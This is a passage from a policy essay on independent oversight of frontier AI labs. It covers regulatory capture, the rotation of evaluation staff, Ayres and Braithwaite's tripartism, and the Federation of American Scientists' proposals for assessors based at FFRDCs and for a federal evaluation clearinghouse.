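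When a description becomes outdated, the decisions based on it need review, as well as the document itself. In the example, the institute might have decided on day −60 that the model needed no special hacking tests. The report on day 45 should automatically trigger a review of that decision and go to everyone who relied on the old plan. A simple list of decisions, with the version of the plan each was based on, would be enough to track this.

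An institute can stagger rotation so that only part of the team changes at a time. If two members of a six-person team are replaced each year, each person stays for three years and four of the six always know the lab. There is little direct evidence that rotation prevents leniency, so an institute should adopt it mainly because staggering keeps most of the team's knowledge of the lab.

Comparing labs without identifying them is harder than comparing banks because there are so few labs. An official may tell a lab that "another company" already has a safeguard, but if the scheme includes five labs, that company must be one of the other four. The institute could wait until several labs have the safeguard, or ask the lab that invented it for permission to describe it. Waiting could leave the other labs without a useful protection for months.

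Published criteria would let labs predict whether they face a review. De Mooy accepts that officials should keep some tests classified. She points out that the US government long published the encryption key lengths its export rules covered but kept its assessment methods secret. She also wants a time limit on reviews, after which a lab may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This limit would protect labs from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released if the institute reviewing it is slow or understaffed.

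De Mooy would allow only a fixed set of outcomes, from unconditional release to a restriction under a named law, each with written reasons. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. These figures would show whether officials ever asked a lab to change anything, without revealing anyone's secrets. The American institute, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

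### A third party at the table

Most of these safeguards depend on officials, and captured officials may not carry them out. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* proposes a remedy called "tripartism", in which a public interest group joins the dealings between agency and firm. The group would see all the information the regulator sees and take part in negotiations. It would also have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court, so it could act if the agency stopped punishing a firm that broke the rules.

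The firm might try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted the role to be contestable, so that a rival group could take over if the first became too friendly with the firm or neglected its own members.

Frontier labs would strongly resist giving an outside group everything the institute sees, and their security concerns would be reasonable. A modest version could let two or three outsiders with security clearance read the plans, attend the main meetings and publish a dissent that reveals no secrets. The right to sue would be of little use where no law requires anything of the lab, so the outsiders could instead have a right to take a complaint to an inspector general or a legislature.

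An association of hospitals might be a good candidate. Its members would suffer if a model helped criminals break into their systems, and unlike an evaluator, it doesn't need a lab's goodwill to do its ordinary work. But it would need money to hire technical experts. The assessors now working inside labs don't fill this role, because the labs chose them and can end the arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that outsiders could agree to keep their reviews private, which might make labs more willing to reveal weak practices. But if these reviewers can never speak publicly, the public has to trust them the same way it trusted the institute.

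### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published two plans for independent assessors. The first, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), would change how the government applies the June executive order. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

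Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which contractors run mainly for government agencies. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers would assess the standards and models, while cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. She also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have such access, with no published rules for choosing them.

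Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but she thinks this is manageable because the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Labs in a hurry to launch may disagree, especially if the assessment has to fit into the same 30 days.

The centers do not depend on the labs for money, so they are more independent of the industry than most private evaluators. They are less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that they rely on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. A center that depends on Pentagon contracts might be reluctant to tell the Pentagon that its officials had treated a lab unfairly. The plan would therefore guard better against officials who are too close to a lab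 than against officials who are hostile to one.

The second plan deals with labs that choose their own auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Labs that opted in would pay fees into the system, so an auditor would have less reason to please the company it was examining. Because the clearinghouse would assign the audits, the auditor would also have less hope of repeat business from that company.

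Labs would lose control over who sees their secrets and might get an auditor who knows little about their systems. Existing evaluators could object too, since they have spent years building trust with particular labs. As long as the scheme is voluntary, a lab that expects a bad report can stay out.
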